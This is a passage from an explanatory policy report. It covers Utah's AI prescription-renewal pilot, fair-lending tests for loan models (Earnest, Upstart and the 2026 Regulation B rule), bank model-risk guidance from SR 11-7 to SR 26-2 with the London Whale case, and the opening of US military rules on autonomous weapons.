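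So the case for the pilot depends heavily on whom it reaches. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI could renew these patients' prescriptions in minutes, at night or in another language. The memo also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed.

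Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but his examples included being unable to afford the drug. The pilot may also attract people who could easily have got a renewal elsewhere. The state acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

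Ordinary renewals are not always careful either. According to the memo, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. But the office concedes that these comparisons are limited. A pharmacist may know the patient, and recent test results and medical records matter most in long-term illness.

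### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and decide whether the drug is still working, and that without that review a patient could spend years on outdated treatment. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) also warns that the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know Doctronic has renewed it, because the company leaves it to patients to tell the doctor.

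The state refused the next day. Officials said several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They offered to review the data with the board and involve it in future proposals. The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should later issue renewals without a doctor's review.

The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. That would allow supervised testing to continue. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the first results, so the evidence did not yet meet the college's standard, although the state had begun an independent evaluation.

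Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two further objections in *JAMA Health Forum*, TechTarget reports. Mello argued that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

The first objection had merit. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, but the state later found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The Nolla contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the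 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) prohibits such disclaimers from the start and provides for sharing data with outside auditors.

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the pilot. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records, but decided against making this compulsory because people without a regular doctor might lose access. The improvements to the pilot listed in the slides for the board include the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and tighter requirements on records.

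Mello's warning about scope still applies, since Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, which the company left out for safety, once the system has a proven record. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and Mello now sits on its healthcare AI advisory group. Other states may follow. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among those with their own sandboxes. A bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

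## Testing loan models for discrimination

Discrimination by a loan model is harder to spot than an AI's mistake in renewing a prescription, which a doctor can often catch from one patient's record. Any single loan refusal may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Lenders in the United States have made that comparison largely because the law has covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In July 2026 the regulation covering most consumer loans stopped recognising disparate impact, which weakened the legal reason to test.

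### A lender accused of not testing

The student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it lends, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement ended the matter without a trial, so this remains an allegation.

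One input to the model was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. If two nurses had the same income, debts and payment history, but one went to a college where 3% of borrowers default and the other to a college where 12% do, the model would treat the second nurse as a worse risk because of other borrowers' defaults. The attorney general alleged that, for one of Earnest's products, this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

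Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which such rules rejected people early. A fairness test that covered only applicants who reached the later stages would miss these refusals, so a lender needs to test the whole process as well as the model.

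The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its staff. A model trained this way can repeat any biases the staff had.

Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and the immigration rule, write policies on using AI, take steps to reduce the risk of unfair lending, and report regularly to the attorney general. The state's announcement does not specify how often Earnest must test its models or how large a gap would require it to change a model.

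### Measuring the gap

The usual measure for approvals is the adverse impact ratio:

Adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate ÷ comparison group's approval rate

If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning sign. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the law firm Relman Colfax on an online lending company, uses a stricter threshold of 0.90.

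A low ratio may be due to chance if there are few applicants. With 20 people in each group, a lender that approved 12 Black and 16 white applicants would also have a ratio of 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The ratio of approval rates can also make a gap look small when a lender approves nearly everyone. Approval rates of 95% and 98% give a ratio of 0.97, but applicants in the first group are two and a half times as likely to be refused.

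To compare interest rates, Relman Colfax used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates vary among all borrowers. If the averages are 18% and 16% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the result is 0.4, above the firm's warning threshold of 0.3.

Neither measure adjusts for income or credit history. Relman Colfax left them out deliberately, because an input can be a legitimate predictor of default and still have a fairer substitute. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, and the firm's experience is that credit models often have a significant gap for at least one group. Under the traditional legal test, the investigation has three steps:

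1. Does the model disadvantage a protected group disproportionately?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same need about as well with a smaller gap?

### Estimating race

US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about their race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask when someone applies for another kind of consumer loan. To calculate the ratio, these lenders have to estimate race. A common method, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in 2014, combines a person's surname with their address:

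P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". As a two-group example, suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%.

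Mistakes in these estimates can hide a gap. Suppose a quarter of the applicants a lender labels Black are really white, and 5% of those it labels white are really Black. If the true approval rates are 60% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants, the lender will measure 65% and 79%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, which would pass the 0.80 test. Mistakes can also exaggerate a gap, for instance if the white applicants who are mislabelled live in poor areas and lenders refuse them unusually often. Relman Colfax did not measure gaps for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for those groups were too inaccurate to use.

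### Choosing between two models

To find a less discriminatory alternative, analysts train many versions of the model. They drop different combinations of inputs and adjust the training settings, then record each version's accuracy and adverse impact ratio. They use estimated race to compare the finished models, but no model has race as an input.

Here is an invented choice between a lender's current model and the best alternative it found, with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

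| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 800 | 790 |
| Black applicants approved | 600 | 680 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Total loans | 1,400 | 1,470 |
| Expected defaults | 70 (5.0%) | 77 (5.2%) |

The alternative has a higher default rate, but it could still earn the lender more money. It adds 63 loans that borrowers repay and 7 on which they default. If each repaid loan earns $1,000, the alternative is more profitable as long as each default costs the lender less than $9,000. At $8,000 per default, the alternative earns $777,000 and the current model earns $770,000. At $10,000, the alternative earns $623,000 and the current model earns $630,000.

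Borrowers' interests matter too, since the seven extra people who default may damage their credit for years. The figure of seven is also partly guesswork, because the lender knows how past borrowers behaved but not how the people it refused would have.

### What the monitor found at Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that scores loan applicants for banks and investors, using information about their education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax and two firms of analysts examine its model and publish reports.

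Upstart had already changed how it used education, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). It now grouped colleges by their graduates' average income rather than their students' average admission test scores. It also compared colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group with one another. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The model can still use differences between colleges, but it no longer rates these colleges lower as a group.

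A close proxy for race, sex or age is an input that predicts default mainly because it reveals one of those characteristics. The monitors found no sign that any single input was a close proxy, but they could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into such a proxy.

Even so, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from 2021 and early 2022. In early 2022 Hispanic applicants and women also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but their ratios were above 0.90. Differences in interest rates stayed within the monitors' limit. The public reports leave out the exact ratios, so an outsider can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or much lower.

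Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may explain much of the gap, but Upstart might still have been able to use a fairer model.

The monitors' search produced two candidates worth discussing, which the table compares with Upstart's model at the time. Error combines mistakes in predicting defaults and early repayments, both of which reduce what investors earn.

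| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so either model would have raised its direct income, while its partners would have borne the expected losses. The profit figures depend on the assumption that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, but the monitors had evidence that it overestimated defaults.

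The monitors concluded that Model 2 was probably a viable alternative. It was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default, so its extra error seems to have come mostly from predicting early repayment. But Upstart replaced its model before the monitors finished the analysis, and they recommended that the company apply the same method to later versions.

### How much accuracy to give up

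Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including one to search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant. But it rejected the monitors' standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

That standard is based on how much a model's measured error varies with the test data. The average error of Upstart's model had a margin of about 10 points either way, and the result of a repeated test should fall within that range about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax argued that by choosing to use the model, Upstart had accepted performance anywhere in this range, so an alternative whose average error fell within it should count as good enough. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

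Upstart instead tests both models on the same samples and measures the difference in their errors. Suppose its model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five samples, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The averages are 1,000 and 1,005, and the margin around the first is about 7 points, so the alternative passes the monitors' test. But it is almost certainly less accurate, because it did worse on every sample.

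Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether a small difference matters in practice, which was the monitors' concern. To investigate, the monitors trained two simpler models on older loans. On loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's. On loans from the following quarter, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of five subsets. The test wasn't fully independent, because the monitors had used later data to decide which inputs to drop.

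The monitors' standard also has a weakness, because its margin depends on how much testing a company does. With Upstart's usual 15 or more samples, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although a less accurate model would cost investors just as much as before. Upstart also had some reason to care about small differences, since its threshold for updating its model is normally an improvement of 1 point.

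Requiring a fairer model to be as accurate as the existing one would rule out almost every alternative. Developers have tuned the existing model for accuracy, so a fairer version will usually score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach can reduce gaps substantially, but the monitors did not verify this.

A lender could avoid much of this argument by deciding before the search how much accuracy it is willing to lose, measured in money and defaults. Some lenders already set this limit at the drop in accuracy they would tolerate in an existing model before rebuilding it, for example 5% on their chosen measure.

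### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, also gives people a right to know why a lender refused them. The lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give the main reasons, which must be more specific than a low score, or explain that the applicant can ask for them.

This is easy with a simple points system, because the lender can list the factors that cost the most points. With a complex model, it has to estimate each factor's effect. One way is to replace the applicant's value with that of a typical approved borrower and see how far the score rises. Take an applicant who scores 610 when the cutoff is 650:

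| Factor replaced | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of debt | 640 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 625 | 15 |
| Income | 615 | 5 |

The notice should name debt first and credit history second. But factors can interact, so changing both may not raise the score by 45 points. The lender should check that changing them together takes the score past 650. If it doesn't, an applicant could fix both problems and still be refused.

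Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate and kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. Accurate notices help people correct mistakes, but they rarely reveal disparate impact. Even if every notice truthfully gave the applicant's college as a reason, no applicant would learn from it that this reason affected Black borrowers more often.

### Auditing language models

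Researchers can test a language model's lending decisions with the swap test that others have used on medical advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), by Bowen, Price and colleagues, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications. The models, from three leading developers, recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In the main experiment, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate.

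Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates. This instruction is easy to add, but a lender would have to confirm that it works on its own model and applications. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

A lender wouldn't normally tell a model the applicant's race, so a more realistic audit would vary details that suggest race, such as names, neighbourhoods and colleges. The lender would still need to calculate the adverse impact ratio for its real applicants, since swap tests can miss bias that comes from other inputs.

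### The 2026 rule

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it to race two years later. From 1977, Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply, recognised an "effects test", or disparate impact test. The CFPB removed the test in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, which includes using an input as a deliberate stand-in for race, and they must still give reasons when they refuse credit.

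The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but has no phrase about results. The Fair Housing Act has one, forbidding actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court relied partly on that phrase in 2015 when it held that the act covers disparate impact. The CFPB says earlier regulators relied only on records of what members of Congress had intended. It also worries that lenders afraid of liability will consider race when setting policies, or avoid useful innovations.

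Critics reply that those records are clear. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The law also lists whether a violation was intentional as a factor in setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. One federal appeals court has held that the law covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

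The critics' best textual argument comes from the same 2015 ruling. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans covers disparate impact, even though that section has no wording about results. The CFPB answers that the Court explained this point only briefly, and that the credit law, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no such wording in any related section. Both readings are plausible, so the outcome will probably depend on how much weight judges give to a law's purpose and history.

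Groups also disagree about whether banning intentional discrimination is enough in practice. Several industry groups told the CFPB that it is. Consumer advocates and state attorneys general said intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. For example, a company might choose an input like the cohort default rate, which Earnest used, simply because it predicts default, and an applicant would then have no intentional discrimination to prove.

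The search for less discriminatory models gives some support to the CFPB's worry, since analysts choose between models partly by their racial effects. But the same model then scores every applicant without using race as an input, which is different from setting a lower standard for one group.

### The lawsuits

Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies challenged the rule in a Washington federal court on 27 May 2026. They argue that it contradicts the law and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also dispute the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. Some of those involved have a financial interest in fair-lending tests. One of the consultancies, BLDS, helped monitor Upstart, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

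Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while it considers the case. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The civil rights group National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second case in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their objections to the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrictions on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to offer disadvantaged groups loans on better terms. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship as another way to help underserved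 borrowers.

### Whether lenders will keep testing

The 2015 ruling still applies to the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender can be liable for disparate impact under federal law. That Act does not cover most personal, car, credit card or student loans. For the loans Earnest and Upstart are best known for, much now depends on state law. Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection law as well as the federal credit law in its case against Earnest, according to the National Law Review. Other states' laws also recognise disparate impact, but borrowers' protection varies by state.

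Federal pressure to test eased before the rule took effect. In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when examining lenders or enforcing the law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Lenders' comments on the draft rule suggest that many planned to continue testing for discrimination. One industry group told the CFPB that other federal and state laws would still require lenders to consider the effects of neutral policies. Several commenters asked the agency to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. Another commenter predicted that banks' compliance programmes would change little because states and private parties could still bring claims.

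These comments describe plans, and outsiders cannot easily check whether lenders have followed them since July because lenders seldom publish their tests. Relman Colfax observed in 2024 that testing was uneven even under the old rule. A national bank that makes mortgages has the strongest reasons to keep testing, while a company that offers only personal loans in states with weak laws faces much less risk if it stops.

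## How banks validate models, and the US guidance of 2026

Besides checking a loan model for discrimination, a bank needs to know that it predicts defaults well enough to rely on. The models the bank uses to value investments, detect fraud and estimate its own losses need to be reliable too. Model risk management is the set of policies and independent checks a bank uses to limit losses from wrong or misused models. US banks based theirs on guidance from 2011, which regulators replaced in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI, so banks have to work out for themselves how to test language models.

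### The checks banks have used since 2011

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the earlier guidance in April 2011. It is usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together.

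For a model that predicts loan defaults, the process works roughly like this:

1. The bank adds the model to an inventory of all the models it is building or using, with its purpose and known limits.
2. It ranks the model by importance. One that decides billions of dollars of lending gets a closer review than one that chooses who receives a brochure.
3. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. If the data come only from years of low unemployment, the model may fail in a recession.
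4. They carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened.
5. After launch, staff keep monitoring the model and adjust or rebuild it if its performance drops too far.

People other than the developers must be able to object at every step. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" in 2011 and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has a bad incentive if their bonus depends on launching the model on time, and no influence if they can't delay the launch.

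### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan's independent review group approved a risk model that contained serious errors. The model was a statistical calculation, not AI, and staff ran it partly on spreadsheets.

Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London had made very large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Rivals called one trader the London Whale. The bank limited such bets using value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR at the 95% level is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

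In January 2012 the traders' positions pushed the bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The lower figure left room under the limit, and the traders added to their positions.

The bank's own task force described what was wrong with the model in its *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013). Staff moved data between spreadsheets by hand, and Fortune (2013) reports that an overworked employee pasted in the wrong figures. One formula also contained a mistake. It was meant to measure how much a rate had changed relative to the average of its old and new values:

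Relative change = (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Every change looked half as large as it was, so the portfolio seemed less volatile and its VaR came out too low. But the mistake may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because staff thought the old model was too cautious and expected the new one to give lower figures.

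### How the model passed review

According to the task force, the model's developer had never built a VaR model and was under pressure to finish quickly because of the breached limit. The review group knew the office was using spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation. It never did, and the reviewers did not follow up. They also required only limited back-testing, which compares past VaR figures with the profits and losses that followed.

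A proper back-test has a good chance of catching an error this large. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution and each day is independent of the others. If a model reports half the true VaR, this is what a reviewer should expect:

| | Correct VaR | Half the correct VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a day's loss exceeds the VaR | 5% | 21% |
| Expected number of such days in 40 | 2 | 8 |
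| Chance of at least 5 such days in 40 | 5% | 93% |

A reviewer who rejected any model with five or more such days in 40 would catch the error 93% of the time and wrongly reject a correct model 5% of the time. Real markets are less regular, and 40 calm days might reveal little about a crisis, but the test needs only two months of data.

The bank also ignored another model's estimate that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which a risk manager dismissed as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion and paid about $1 billion in fines. It had stopped using the new VaR model by May 2012, according to a news report quoted by Better Markets. The faulty model was only one cause of the losses, since managers also let the traders exceed other risk limits.

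### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance called SR 26-2. The OCC's name for it is Bulletin 2026-13. The main differences, many of them set out in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), are:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
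|---|---|---|
| Banks it is most relevant to | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those based on mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Reviewers need "sufficient independence", but rigour matters more than structure |
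| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

(Agentic AI can take actions, such as making a payment, as well as produce text.)

The new guidance also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning the findings examiners use to make a bank fix a problem. But a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets regulators act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. So an examiner can no longer criticize a bank just for failing to validate a model, and has to connect that failure to a violation or unsafe practice.

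Some of the changes bear on what went wrong at JPMorgan. The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it was a complex statistical method, but the part that failed was a simple division. Orrick notes that the new text drops the detailed discussion of checking computer code and back-testing VaR. Under the new text, an urgent business need, which JPMorgan's office would probably have claimed, may also justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers safeguards such as limits on its use.

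JPMorgan's reviewers were organisationally separate from the developers and still approved a bad model, which supports the regulators' view that an independent department doesn't guarantee a good review. Weakening independence could still be risky, because reviewers with less protection may find it even harder to resist a business unit in a hurry.

### Reasons, welcome and worry

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators attribute the change to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) adds in its news release that it wants to reduce unnecessary burden. Orrick explains that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

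The agencies describe generative and agentic AI only as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect a bank to choose suitable controls using its general risk management practices.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion column, argues that delay has risks too. Criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating anything first, so a bank may become less safe by spending a year validating its defensive tools.

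The other column accepts that the old framework was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also points out that SR 11-7 assumed one model with one owner. When AI agents work in sequence, each uses the previous one's output, so a mistake by the first can spread through the whole process. For generative AI, the objection about the missing replacement seems the stronger point, because flexibility mainly helps banks that already know how to test these systems.

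### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since.

The OCC, acting alone, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order from the autumn, the framework calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank may judge risk by the consequences of failure and by how much authority a system has, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

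Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt the usual validation principles to models that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. The framework suggests monitoring for rare but serious failures as well as average performance. It sets no requirements for banks, but it shows them what an examiner may ask about.

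Regulators were already raising AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). There is a separate dispute over what examiners can do with the answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

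### Why language models are hard to validate

A loan-default model takes a fixed set of inputs and produces one number, which the bank can later compare with whether the borrower repaid. All the usual checks are harder to run on a language model.

Reviewers can't fully assess conceptual soundness because the bank usually rents the model from a company that keeps the training data and design private. Banks already have this problem with other vendors' products. SR 26-2 suggests comparing a model with others when its theory is hard to examine, but a comparison shows only which model does better on the chosen questions.

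Outcomes analysis needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, but a 40-page report may have many good summaries, and no later event shows which was best. Staff can also use a summarising tool for tasks that nobody tested, such as drafting a reply to a complaint.

Monitoring is difficult because the vendor may change the model. For medical devices, the FDA can approve a list of planned changes in advance, but banks have no equivalent process for models they rent. Among American Banker columns on generative AI's exclusion from the guidance, *Regulatory silence* was the first to focus on this problem. It quotes practitioners who consider it "nearly impossible" to validate such tools before deployment.

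A bank can't validate everything a language model might do, but it can limit staff to using the model for a narrow purpose and test it for that purpose.

### What Morgan Stanley did

In September 2023 Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Advisers ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers from the bank's library of about 100,000 research and procedure documents. This restriction makes evaluation easier because a reviewer can check an answer against the document it came from.

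Morgan Stanley tested the model on each intended use before rolling it out, according to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Advisers and the staff who wrote the prompts graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the prompts. The bank also runs a set of sample questions every day to look for new weaknesses. This practice, which software engineers call regression testing, partly replaces outcomes analysis.

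The overall score is not enough to judge an update. Imagine a bank that tests two versions of a model on 400 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 366 | 14 | 380 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

Accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, but the new version gets 14 questions wrong that the old one got right. If several of those questions concern tax rules or withdrawal penalties, the bank should probably keep the old version until it has fixed the errors.

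Daily repetition also helps when a model's answers vary. If a model gets a particular question wrong 2% of the time, a single test will probably miss the problem, while thirty daily tests have a 45% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98³⁰).

OpenAI, which sold the model, reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. This suggests that advisers find it useful, but it doesn't establish that the answers are right, and OpenAI's account gives no error rate. The answers reach clients through an adviser but, as in the Kenyan clinics, the bank needs to measure how well that safeguard works.

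### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, helps firms test AI in real use through its AI Live Testing scheme, which is for firms with a system that is nearly ready to launch. FCA staff and a technical partner, Advai, discuss with each firm how to evaluate the system and what safeguards it needs. In December 2025, the FCA announced the first group of firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and it planned to start a second group in April 2026. Unlike Utah's prescribing pilots, the scheme does not waive any rules, and taking part does not mean that the FCA has approved the system.

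In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, has its own model risk principles. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover AI models and make independent validation one of five main principles, so they are closer to SR 11-7 than to its replacement.

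Singapore's central bank proposed broader guidelines in November 2025. Its *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rank each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to that ranking, from development to retirement. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the draft would give firms 12 months to comply once the guidelines are final. Under the draft, a bank would have to list a customer service chatbot alongside its AI credit models, whereas SR 26-2 covers the credit models but not the chatbot.

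## How the US military approves AI before use

The US military writes its own rules for AI weapons, tests the weapons and approves them itself, whereas banks have outside supervisors who can examine their models. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

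### Which weapons need senior review

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself all the way. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model and attacks what it finds is autonomous, because no operator selected the individual tank.

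The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported of the 2023 version. It sorts weapons by how they select targets and what they attack:

| Weapon | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile fired at a chosen tank | No |
| Supervised defence of bases or crewed vehicles, against objects only | A gun that shoots down incoming rockets | No |
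| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, against objects only | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones | No |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer that disables a drone | No |
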